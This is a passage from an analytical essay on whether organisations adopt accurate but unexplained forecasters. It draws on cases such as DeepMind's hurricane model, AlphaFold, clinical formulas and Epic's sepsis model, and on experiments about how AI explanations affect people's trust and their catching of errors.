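Alexander expects AI to make many more questions available for betting. Human experts won't spend days studying a question for a small profit, but hundreds of AI agents could bet on each one at almost no cost, and members of the public could submit their own questions. Schwarz considers this an inefficient way to get a good forecast, because people need an incentive to do the research but you can simply ask an AI. The AI itself needs no incentive, but a market would give the companies that build and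 sell AIs a financial reason to correct a bias that their customers might otherwise never notice.

Alexander's two options may also become more alike over time. If one AI wins nearly all its rivals' money, the market price will be little more than that AI's forecast, and rival forecasts will no longer offset its errors. People who rely on the price to avoid depending on any one AI would then be depending on that AI.

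The best trading AI might not be for sale. Schwarz said that hedge funds are extremely secretive and that if one had found a way to profit from superforecasting, outsiders probably wouldn't find out. Selling the forecasts would move prices and reduce the fund's own profits. Competition in finance could therefore reward an unexplained forecaster without anyone outside the fund being able to use it.

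### Institutions that don't bet

Traders who act on bad forecasts lose their own money, and with it their influence on prices. Most organisations that use forecasts face no such direct penalty. Friedman allowed for this when he wrote that a business which behaves badly can survive only through "the addition of resources from the outside". A ministry gets almost all its funding from outside, and its budget may grow after it ignores an accurate warning of a war. A hospital seldom goes bankrupt for ignoring an accurate forecast of which patients will deteriorate, though some of those patients may die as a result.

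Ordinary firms can go bankrupt, but forecasts usually affect only a small part of their business. Anna gained on Ben quickly because both of them bet everything in every round. If each had bet only 1% of their wealth and kept the rest in cash, her advantage would at first have been about a hundredth as large, and she would typically have needed well over 10,000 rounds to become nine times as rich. Similarly, a manufacturer that forecasts exchange rates slightly better than its rivals may still fail because its products are poor. Competition should therefore reward accurate forecasts most in businesses such as trading and insurance, where forecasts determine most of the profit.

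Organisations could also pick up good forecasting practices by copying each other. Blume and Easley left this out of their models, partly because they thought economists knew too little about it. They suggested that people in slow markets, such as housing in a small town, may learn from each other faster than trading moves wealth between them. Government is slower still, so a ministry is more likely to adopt an AI forecaster because another ministry did well with it than because competition threatens its existence. But officials can only copy successes they can see, and a forecaster's effect on a ministry's results is even harder to measure than the forecaster's accuracy.

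Prediction markets already test whether organisations will use accurate numbers without being forced to. In *Mantic Monday*, Alexander described a market that gave Iran's supreme leader a 20% chance of losing power by February 2026. Several thousand people had put $6 million into the question, and he thought their estimate was probably about as accurate as anyone could get. Yet news articles about the protests in Iran didn't mention it, and he saw little sign that such markets had changed society. He wondered whether people hadn't yet realised the markets were useful, or whether the difference between a 20% and a 40% chance rarely changes what an official does.

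A trader can profit from a forecast without explaining it, but a company that sells forecasts to such organisations earns nothing until a client believes them. The Hindustan Times noted that AI forecasters' ability to explain their reasoning helps persuade decision-makers to take their forecasts seriously. If clients can't easily tell which company is more accurate, they may buy from the one with the most convincing explanations, even when a rival's unexplained forecasts are slightly better.

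## Where more accurate predictors were adopted and where they were not

Outside finance, an organisation can ignore an accurate predictor for years and stay in business, so it usually adopts one only if its staff want to or someone makes them. Since at least the 1950s, researchers have offered experts predictors that beat the experts' own judgment. Hurricane forecasters came to rely on an opaque AI model within two seasons, but most clinical psychologists still predict without the simple formulas that have outscored them for seventy years.

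### AI models in weather forecasting

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) supplies forecasts to the weather services of 35 countries. Its traditional model calculates future weather from the laws of physics. In February 2025, ECMWF put a neural network trained on records of past weather into regular service alongside it. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on many measures, using about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the AI model typically reduced errors by 5 to 15% in forecasts several days ahead. It located tropical cyclones more accurately than the physics model but tended to underestimate their strength.

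ECMWF still runs the physics model, and it upgraded both models on the same day in May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). Both models start from the same estimate of the current atmosphere, which ECMWF builds by combining about 60 million observations with an earlier short-range forecast. ECMWF has therefore added an opaque model without replacing the one whose equations meteorologists know, and national weather services can use either or both.

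The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its live forecasts in 2025, and the best of them came from Google DeepMind. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared that season's forecasts with where the storms went. The table gives the average error in nautical miles (one is about 1.15 miles).

| Forecaster | Atlantic, 3 days ahead | Atlantic, 5 days ahead | Eastern Pacific, 3 days ahead | Eastern Pacific, 5 days ahead |
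|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's model | 66.5 | 173.1 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| Hurricane Center's official forecast | 81.4 | 168.5 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| European physics model | 102.7 | 174.5 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| American physics model | 128.6 | 362.3 | 78.2 | 159.1 |

DeepMind's three-day forecast errors in the Atlantic were 18% smaller than the center's and 35% smaller than the European physics model's. The center's forecasters could see DeepMind's output and might have done worse without it, so their forecasts were not independent of DeepMind's. These figures are based on 103 forecasts, but the effective sample is smaller because the forecasts come from a season with only 13 named storms.

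DeepMind's model had no such lead in predicting storm strength. Three days ahead, the model's and the center's forecasts of Atlantic wind speeds were both off by 14.6 knots on average, and the center's were more accurate in the eastern Pacific.

DeepMind's model kept its lead on storm tracks into 2026. Its five-day track forecasts up to 6 September were as much as 30% more accurate than the center's, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, told AFP that the center had by then added the model to some of the forecast blends its staff consult (The Straits Times, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026).

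When Hurricane Isaias formed that autumn, the center went further and matched its official forecast closely to DeepMind's, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. Most physics models predicted a weaker storm on a different track, and the early ones pointed towards southeastern Louisiana. The center made its choice before anyone knew that Isaias would come ashore near Destin, Florida, as DeepMind's model had predicted from the start. Still, one storm is little evidence.

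Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, said in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that relying on a model forecasters can't explain "makes us a little uncomfortable" because they like to know why an answer is right. The center's director, Michael Brennan, gave three reasons for trusting the model anyway, though none of them explains why a particular storm should turn east. The model had a good record, its forecasts for Isaias had changed less from run to run than those of the physics models, and the center had helped Google train it on the center's own reconstructions of past storms.

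The public doesn't always receive the most accurate model's output, because the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. Officials can't reverse an evacuation order every six hours. DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, but its forecasts jumped back and forth, while the center's moved steadily east.

The center still publishes a written discussion with each forecast. In October 2025 it predicted that Hurricane Melissa would reach Category 5, the highest, while the storm was still in Category 1. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that the forecasters cited DeepMind's model as one source of their confidence. The explanation given to the public therefore relied partly on an unexplained forecast.

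Forecasters still use physics models to understand a storm's surroundings, for example to judge whether strong winds higher up will tear the storm apart. In *What the Models Do and What they Don’t Do*, a slide presentation for the center, Cangialosi rated AI models good for track and intensity but "not good for analyzing environment".

The center adopted the model quickly partly because it scores every forecast, including its own, within months. Federal law also sets targets for the center. Its 2025 target for average two-day Atlantic track error was no more than 52 nautical miles, and the actual error was 53.4. Residents suffer most from a bad forecast, but a better model also improves the center's published results. The center tested the AI models before using them operationally, as its science officer explained in WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026).

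### AlphaFold

Biologists even more readily accepted AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins without explaining its predictions. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* reports that the main public database held about 170,000 shapes in 2020, most of them from experiments. By 2024 AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million.

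Biologists could see how accurate AlphaFold was from a blind contest called CASP. The organisers give every team the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have found but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold's error in placing the backbone of a typical protein was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

AlphaFold doesn't explain how a protein folds, and biologists still have no general principle that would predict how one will. AlphaFold gives each part of a predicted structure a confidence score from 0 to 100. The score comes without reasons, but researchers can use it to decide which parts to rely on, much as they might use a calibrated probability.

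According to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, most scientists who use AlphaFold's predicted protein structures take them at face value. In drug discovery, for example, researchers have used software to design molecules that fit a predicted structure. They tested the chosen molecules in the laboratory but not the structure itself. The paper doesn't cite a survey to support "most", and some specialists are more careful. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and found that even some high-confidence ones were wrong in places. They advised treating the predictions as hypotheses.

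Researchers who rely on a wrong protein structure waste their own time and money, so they have good reason to care about accuracy. They also gave up very little by accepting AlphaFold, because for most proteins nobody had an explained prediction of similar quality. The alternative was an expensive experiment or no structure.

### Formulas and clinical judgment

Psychologists have the longest record of rejecting more accurate predictors. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, on questions such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in nearly all of them.

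In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from psychology and medicine that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas and other mechanical methods. The mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly more accurate in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were clearly more accurate in 6 to 16%. Relative to the mechanical methods, experienced clinicians did no better than inexperienced ones, and clinicians did worse when they had interviewed the person.

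Many of the formulas were simple. In 1965 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg looked for a way to distinguish psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a standard personality questionnaire. His rule was to add three of the scores, subtract two others and diagnose psychosis if the result was 45 or more. The rule was right for 70% of patients. The 29 clinicians who judged the same questionnaires averaged 62%, and the best reached 67%.

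Few clinicians changed their practice. When Scott Vrieze and Grove surveyed American clinical psychologists in 2009, nearly all reported making predictions by clinical judgment, and fewer than a third reported using mechanical methods.

A lack of explanations can't account for clinicians' reluctance to adopt statistical rules, because they could check Goldberg's rule with a pencil, while their own intuition was much harder to inspect. In a 1996 article, Grove and Meehl suggested other causes, including fear of losing work to a machine, attachment to a professional self-image, and the belief that statistics about groups don't apply to individuals. They thought the last belief was mistaken because a clinician who relies on experience is also generalising from earlier patients.

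Clinicians also had little to lose by ignoring the formulas. A psychologist who wrongly predicts that a patient will recover may never learn the outcome, and earns the same fee either way. The formulas' advantage was modest. In about half of the studies they did about as well as clinicians, so a clinician who had read the research could reasonably doubt that a formula would help with a particular task. But formulas cost less than an expert's time, so a tie should often have favored them.

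Medicine has adopted formulas more widely where official guidelines tell doctors to use them. British doctors use a calculator called QRISK to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and the advice about statins in national guidelines depends partly on the result. A committee that had read the evidence decided whether the formula was better than doctors' judgment, so individual doctors didn't have to.

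### Credit scores and the duty to give reasons

Lenders had stronger reasons to accept statistical prediction, since they lose money when borrowers default. In a 2013 article, Liran Einav, Mark Jenkins and Jonathan Levin estimated that switching to automated credit scoring raised a large American car-finance company's profits by roughly $1,000 a loan. The company gained about equally from screening out risky borrowers and from offering larger loans to safe ones. By then credit scores had long been standard in American lending.

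In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives refused applicants a right to the specific reasons, so lenders can't use a credit score without any explanation. A traditional scorecard makes the reasons easy to identify because it adds up points for each factor. Suppose an applicant loses 40 points for high card balances, 25 for a short credit history and 5 for a recent loan application. The lender can accurately report the first two as the main reasons because they lowered the score most.

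A lender that scores applicants with a neural network has to estimate afterwards how much each factor lowered a refused applicant's score. The estimate can depend on which other applicant, or which average, the lender uses for comparison, so two reasonable methods may produce different reasons for the same refusal.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the law against many lenders, said that a lender can't escape the duty by claiming that its model is too complex to explain. The bureau withdrew dozens of its guidance documents in May 2025 under a new administration, but the duty doesn't depend on guidance because Congress wrote it into the statute.

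Credit scoring therefore only partly supports the market-selection argument. Competition pushed lenders towards accurate statistical models, which is consistent with the argument. But the demand for explanations came from a law that protects applicants, not from the lenders who used the scores. Some lenders have adopted more complex models and produce the required reasons after the model has scored the applicant, so the law makes opaque models harder to use but does not prevent their use.

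### Crowd forecasts in American intelligence

American intelligence agencies tested better forecasting methods more thoroughly than almost any other organisation, then made little use of them. From 2011 to 2015 the agencies' research arm, IARPA, ran a tournament in which university teams forecast world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, identified the first superforecasters. According to its co-leader Philip Tetlock, its combined forecasts beat the official control group's by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

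It is harder to say how much better superforecasters were than professional analysts. A common claim is that superforecasters beat analysts with access to classified information by about 30%. That figure comes from a comparison with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal market where analysts traded on geopolitical questions. Good Judgment used a better method of combining individual forecasts, which may explain part of the gap.

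The internal market opened in 2010 and closed in 2020. Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz interviewed officials to find out why the agencies had given it up, and blamed bureaucratic obstacles more than inaccuracy. The Pentagon had already cancelled a planned market on events in the Middle East in 2003, after senators denounced it as betting on terrorism.

A probability from a prediction market also fits badly into the agencies' work, because their written standards require analysts to describe their sources, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives, and a probability alone includes none of this. The agencies also rarely suffer the consequences of a bad forecast, since most of the harm from a war they failed to predict falls on the president and the public.

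In Asterisk (2026), Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch wrote that Google, Microsoft, the CIA and British intelligence analysts have all experimented with internal prediction markets, with varying success but always on a small scale. He also wrote that Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with "minimal institutional impact".

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have also widely adopted a predictor without good evidence that it was accurate. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to many American hospitals, offered them a model that warned staff when a patient seemed likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals installed it, although independent researchers had published little about its performance.

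Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on about 38,500 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. The model scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who didn't 63% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and Epic had reported 76 to 83%. At the alert level the researchers examined, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

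Epic disputed the study, partly because hospitals can adjust the model to their own patients. In 2022 it revised the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before using it. The original version's inputs included doctors' orders for antibiotics, so some of its warnings may have come after a doctor already suspected infection.

The model spread because it was easy to install. A hospital that already used Epic's records didn't have to find a supplier, move any data or train staff on a new program. The hospital also had no simple way to see the model's errors, since nurses who answer many false alarms don't know how many cases it has missed. Those errors affected patients, whose cases were missed, and staff, who had to answer the false alarms. Adoption is therefore weak evidence of accuracy when the buyer doesn't check the predictions against outcomes.

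### Who buys AI forecasts in 2026

Companies selling AI forecasts have found their quickest customers in finance. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds move fast if they think they can make money from something. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the rival firm Mantic, said some of its customers already use its forecasts in trading decisions. Mantic also sends a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry, and it has worked for the British government. All of this comes from the sellers, who don't give sales figures or show how often clients act on the forecasts.

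People who work on forecasting have proposed several reasons for the weak demand elsewhere, including concern for status. A forecaster whose accuracy is scored can show that a senior official's judgment is poor, and that official often decides whether to buy the forecasts. This explanation fits the psychologists and the intelligence agencies, but hurricane forecasters also had reputations to protect. They may have felt less threatened because they kept the final decision and their center had published its own errors for decades.

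Another reason is that most public forecasts don't answer questions that decision-makers are asking. Schwarz gave the example of Kalshi, which from 2021 offered weekly questions about Covid-19 case numbers and vaccinations, as experts had recommended. Traders put only about $8,000 into each one, and he found no hospital system or disease agency that used the prices. Markets on interest rates attracted far more money, but banks could already get similar forecasts from futures prices and economists.

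He did find some demand for forecasts of risks such as military strikes and bank failures. By his count, Kalshi and Polymarket had 2,821 markets on such risks, with $3.8 billion in trading. News organisations increasingly quote these prices, so shipping companies and energy traders see them without visiting a betting site. This suggests that convenience helps good forecasts get adopted, as it did with bad sepsis alerts.

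The format of a forecast may also discourage its use, because a bare probability doesn't compare the actions an official could take. Metaculus tried to address this by asking what would follow from adopting a particular policy, but Schwarz reported that institutions didn't take up those forecasts either.

The remaining explanation is that forecasts lack reasons. Schwarz, who sells explained forecasts, thinks people want histories, narratives and the chance to ask follow-up questions as well as accurate probabilities. He invited readers to look up a topic they care about on Polymarket and then ask the chatbot Claude about it. He bet that they would prefer Claude's answer "even if it is less accurate", but this is a guess rather than a measured result.

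AI forecasters could help distinguish between these explanations. They cheaply give reasons and answer a client's own questions, so demand should grow quickly if those were the main things missing. If officials mainly dislike being outscored, cheaper and better forecasts won't change much.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Could users see how accurate it was? | Did users pay for errors? | Reasons on offer | Outcome |
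|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's hurricane model | Yes, storm by storm | Partly, in published scores | None | Major input within two seasons |
| AlphaFold | Yes, in blind tests | Yes, in wasted research | Confidence scores only | Wide use |
| Credit scores | Yes, in defaults | Yes | Main factors, as the law requires | Standard practice |
| Clinical formulas | In journals, but seldom in their own work | Rarely | The whole formula | Little use in psychology |
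| Crowd forecasts in intelligence | Yes, in tournaments | Rarely | Few | Trials that ended |
| Epic's sepsis model | Not without a special study | Rarely | Little published detail | Wide use despite poor accuracy |
| AI forecasts for hedge funds | Partly, in trading results | Yes | Often a written rationale | Early sales |

Experts did not consistently favor predictors they could understand. Psychologists did not adopt formulas they could read in full, while biologists and hurricane forecasters accepted models that nobody can explain. This is good evidence against the claim that experts will always refuse a predictor they can't understand.

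Adoption corresponds more closely to whether users themselves lose something when a prediction is wrong. Lenders, traders and laboratory researchers do, and all of them have adopted accurate predictors or have begun to. Seeing a predictor's accuracy doesn't seem to be enough, since the intelligence agencies ran the tournament that revealed the superforecasters' skill and still didn't adopt their forecasts. Ease of use also matters. AlphaFold's structures are free to download, Google DeepMind (2026) released its cyclone model openly, and Epic's model came with software that hospitals already had.

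We can't tell from seven cases which of these conditions matters most. Users who suffer from a predictor's errors usually also track them carefully, so the two effects are hard to separate. It is also easier to judge whether users "could see" a predictor's accuracy once we know what they did. The hurricane model has been in use for only two seasons, and its users have not yet experienced a major failure. Most of the successes also differ from forecasting a war, because lenders and biologists make thousands of similar predictions, and even a quiet hurricane season produces hundreds of forecasts that someone can score.

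In none of the seven cases did users reject an opaque predictor for lack of reasons when it was visibly much more accurate and they bore the consequences of their own errors. Such a case would count strongly against the market-selection argument. But it may be missing because researchers mostly study predictors that became popular or had determined advocates, and companies that turn down an opaque model rarely publish their reasons.

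## What explanations do to trust and to catching errors

Experimenters can measure what an explanation contributes by changing it and keeping everything else the same. Adoption records can't isolate this effect, because predictors with and without reasons also differ in accuracy, price and convenience. Experiments have tested two objections to the market-selection argument. The first is that people won't rely on a forecast that comes without reasons. The second is that reasons help people catch a forecaster's mistakes, so they make better decisions with explained forecasts even if those forecasts are slightly worse.

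### Whether people trust a bare number

For a 2015 article, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast how well MBA students would do, using details from the students' applications. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's accuracy or on a person's, usually their own. In the first of five experiments, about two-thirds of people who had not seen the model's results chose the model, compared with about a quarter of those who had. Many people chose against the model even after watching it outperform them. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

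None of these participants received reasons for the model's forecasts, and most were willing to bet on it until they saw it make mistakes. Visible errors put them off more than the lack of an explanation did. This is especially a problem for forecasters who give probabilities, because a client who counts every unlikely outcome as a mistake will soon give up on even the best forecaster. In 2018 the same researchers reported a partial remedy. Many more people chose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even by only a couple of points.

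Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency in a 2019 article. They measured how far people moved towards a piece of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

In one experiment, about 200 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph and then received advice. Everyone saw the same number, but the researchers told some people that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers scored how much each person relied on the advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it completely. The average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. National security professionals, by contrast, gave little weight to advice from either source when they made forecasts, and their accuracy suffered.

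These two sets of results can be reconciled by differences in how the studies were set up. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and they could blend its advice with their own judgment. Dietvorst's usually had to choose between the model and a person. A ministry that receives an AI forecast is at first in a position like that of Logg's participants, because it can combine the forecast with its own judgment. As forecasts resolve and the ministry sees some of the errors, its position becomes more like the one in Dietvorst's studies.

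Kartik Hosanagar of the Wharton School and three colleagues compared the effects of explanations and feedback on results. In two online experiments, with 800 and 711 participants, people predicted whether couples who met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They made each prediction alone and then again after seeing an AI's prediction. Knowledge at Wharton reports that explaining how the AI reached its predictions had no significant effect on how much people relied on it, while telling them whether its predictions had been right had a larger effect. Neither made participants much more accurate.

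Some participants stopped trusting the AI after a single failure. Others trusted it too much, such as someone who started at 25%, saw the AI's forecast of 50% and moved to 75%. That shift was twice as large as the AI's forecast could justify (a weight of advice of 2). Speed dating also gives quick feedback, but a client who asks about a war in 2030 will get none for years and may have little except the rationale to go on until then.

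Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues surveyed 2,475 people in seven studies, published in 2022, and found that they valued AI systems with explainable decisions, especially when the stakes were high or the system allocated something scarce. But when participants had to choose between accuracy and explanations, they favored accuracy, most strongly under those same conditions. The systems were imaginary and the researchers stated how accurate they were, so participants didn't face the buyer's usual difficulty of finding out which system is more accurate.

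### Early experiments on catching errors

In experiments with 3,800 people, published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether seeing how a model works helps people notice when it goes wrong. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some could see the facts and how much each one counted, while others saw only the predicted price.

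People who could see the two-fact formula were better at predicting its prices than people who saw only the prices. But they did not follow it noticeably more closely, and they were worse at correcting its large mistakes. For example, the formula overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it gave so much weight to bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from how odd the apartment was. When the researchers pointed out unusual features, people who could see the formula no longer did worse.

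Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, and answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose AI systems about as accurate as the participants, so that each could benefit from the other. People did better when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence in it. Adding explanations didn't improve their results further, but made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

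### Explanations written by language models

Older explanations were often highlighted words or lists of weighted factors. A language model can write a paragraph-long explanation that reads like an expert's, which could make its errors easier to spot or more convincing.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta suggested an answer, which was right half the time. Its answer came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones.

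Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) got a much better result for explanations in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten hard LSAT questions each, chosen so that the AI's answer was right on six and wrong on four. One group saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw reasons written by ChatGPT, reasons written by human experts, or the AI's probability for each option. When the AI was wrong, students who saw ChatGPT's reasons rejected its answer and chose the right one 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for students who saw only the AI's answer.

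In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), 125 high-school graduates judged whether an AI had correctly solved problems from India's engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve. Each saw four right answers and four wrong ones. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

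| Study | What people saw | Accepted right answers | Caught wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, factual questions | Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| | With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| | With links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| | With explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT questions | Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| | With ChatGPT's reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% |
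| | With experts' reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| | With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Palod and colleagues, science and mathematics | Answer only | 60.4% | 45.8% |
| | With full reasoning | 75.0% | 46.0% |
| | With summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 49.0% |
| | With argument in favor | 74.0% | 42.0% |
| | With arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% |

The LSAT result comes from a small sample, with 20 students in each group. The increase from 27.5% to 47.5% is the difference between catching 22 and 38 of 80 wrong answers. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large, but each student made four of the judgments, so the evidence is weaker than 80 independent judgments per group would provide. Cohen and colleagues did not directly test the difference in recovery between those two groups, and they report exactly the same test statistic for recovery as for overall accuracy, which may be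 a copying error. The gain in overall accuracy, from 48.5% to 72.5%, was statistically clear.

The evidence of harm in the science and mathematics study is weaker than its abstract implies. People who saw the model's full reasoning accepted 54.0% of wrong answers, and people who saw no reasoning accepted 54.2%. The figure was 58.0% for people who saw an argument for the answer and 46.9% for people who saw arguments for and against it. With about 100 judgments of wrong answers in each group, chance could easily produce differences of this size, and the main text reports no significance tests. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of the answers people believed that were wrong. That share was 47.3% for people who saw no explanation and lower for every group that saw one.

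The explanations that helped people catch errors all gave the reader material that counted against the AI's answer. Cohen's team had asked ChatGPT to comment on every option, so a student could compare the case for the suggested answer with the case for the right one. Explanations that gave arguments for and against an answer did this openly. In Kim's study, three of the explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, and dividing the first by the second gives about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones, so they still missed or ignored the contradictions most of the time.

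Links to sources also give readers a way to find contrary evidence, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who didn't. Some of this difference may be because more careful people are more likely to click.

The effect of an explanation also depends on the task. Cohen's team gave another 100 students puzzles in which they had to find the missing picture in a pattern. The students were right 24.6% of the time on their own and 53.5% to 60.5% of the time with the AI's answer, whatever else they were shown. Those who read a language model's explanation recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, and those who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5%, but this difference was not statistically significant. In a smaller study, 27 students saw the AI's answer first and the explanation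 afterwards. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

A 2026 dermatology study in *Nature Medicine* had a similar result. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, every type of explanation made non-experts more accurate at telling whether moles were cancerous, largely because they tended to defer to the AI. Explanations by language models were especially persuasive. Deferring works well if the AI is usually right, but people who defer don't catch its errors.

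### When a person still adds something

As with chess engines, a person improves on an AI only by correcting more wrong answers than he or she spoils right ones. If the AI is right with probability q, and the person accepts its right answers with probability c and corrects its wrong ones with probability w, the condition is

(1 − q)w > q(1 − c).

In the LSAT study, c was 0.892 and w was 0.475 when students saw ChatGPT's reasons, so the students would improve on the AI as long as it was right less than about 81% of the time. When they saw only the AI's answer, the limit was about 42%. Explanations therefore greatly widened the range of AI accuracy over which the students helped. But if an AI were right 95% of the time and the students reacted to it in the same way, they would lower the combined accuracy to 87%, and it would be better to leave them out. People might overrule an AI more carefully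 if they knew it was that accurate, which would raise the limit.

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) found a case where human input made real forecasts less accurate. They asked language models and people to predict which of 30 American technology projects, all still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, would raise more. The models compared every pair of projects, and the researchers turned these comparisons into rankings. The people were 346 managers, who also compared pairs, and three investors with MBAs, who ranked all 30 projects.

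The ranking from the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking and put about 79% of pairs in the right order. The best investor's ranking had a correlation of 0.45 and put about 60% of pairs in the right order, while the managers' combined ranking had a correlation of 0.19. Merging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone.

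A little algebra shows why adding a weaker forecaster can hurt. If two forecasters' scores have correlations of r₁ and r₂ with the outcome, and a correlation of ρ with each other, then an equal average of the two has a correlation with the outcome of

(r₁ + r₂) / √(2(1 + ρ)).

Averaging Gemini's ranking, which scored 0.74, with the investor's, which scored 0.45, beats Gemini alone only if the correlation between the two rankings (ρ) is below about 0.29. If the merged ranking was roughly an equal average, its score of 0.67 implies that ρ was about 0.58. The investor mostly agreed with Gemini, and where the two disagreed, Gemini was usually closer to the truth.

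This finding has little to do with explanations, because nobody worked with the AI or read its reasons before making a forecast. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that people might add more if they did. With only 30 projects, the fall from 0.74 to 0.67 could be partly luck. The managers were also better at finding the winners than their overall ranking suggests. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the five most successful ones, while the best investor's top five raised only 50%. An investor who can fund only five projects cares more about choosing those well than about the order of the other 25.

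### What makes an explanation checkable

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have argued that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. For example, an AI that solves a maze can draw its route, and checking that the route crosses no walls takes much less effort than finding it.

LSAT questions are similar because everything the reader needs is in the passage and the answer options. If the AI's explanation is that an option assumes something not in the passage, the reader can check the passage. The reader doesn't have to trust the AI or know how it arrived at the answer, because whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on who wrote it.

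A reader can check only part of a forecast's rationale this way. They can look up its facts, redo its arithmetic, and notice mixed-up units or the omission of a scheduled vote, but they can't easily check how much each fact should count. Suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance of an attack and then learns that troops have moved to the border. If such movements are twice as common before attacks as at other times, the chance rises to about 18%. If they are four times as common, it rises to about 31%. The rationale may read the same in either case, saying that an attack was unlikely but the troop movements make it more likely. The AI forecaster that gave a 7% chance of halving the rate of colds could have offered nearly the same reasons for 3% or 12%.

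A student's answer to a logic question can also be checked at once, while a single outcome rarely shows whether a forecast was good. Experiments on factual and logic questions therefore can't settle whether rationales help people improve on an AI's forecasts. To find out, researchers would need to compare, over many forecasting questions, the Brier scores of people who see the rationales with those of people who see only the probabilities.

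An experiment on energy forecasts comes closer, although two language models stood in for non-expert readers. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used a statistical model to forecast a French household's weekly electricity use. A standard method called SHAP estimated how much each input, such as the previous week's use, raised or lowered each forecast relative to the model's average forecast. Language models then turned these estimates into short written explanations. The two stand-in readers judged the forecasts with and without the explanations.

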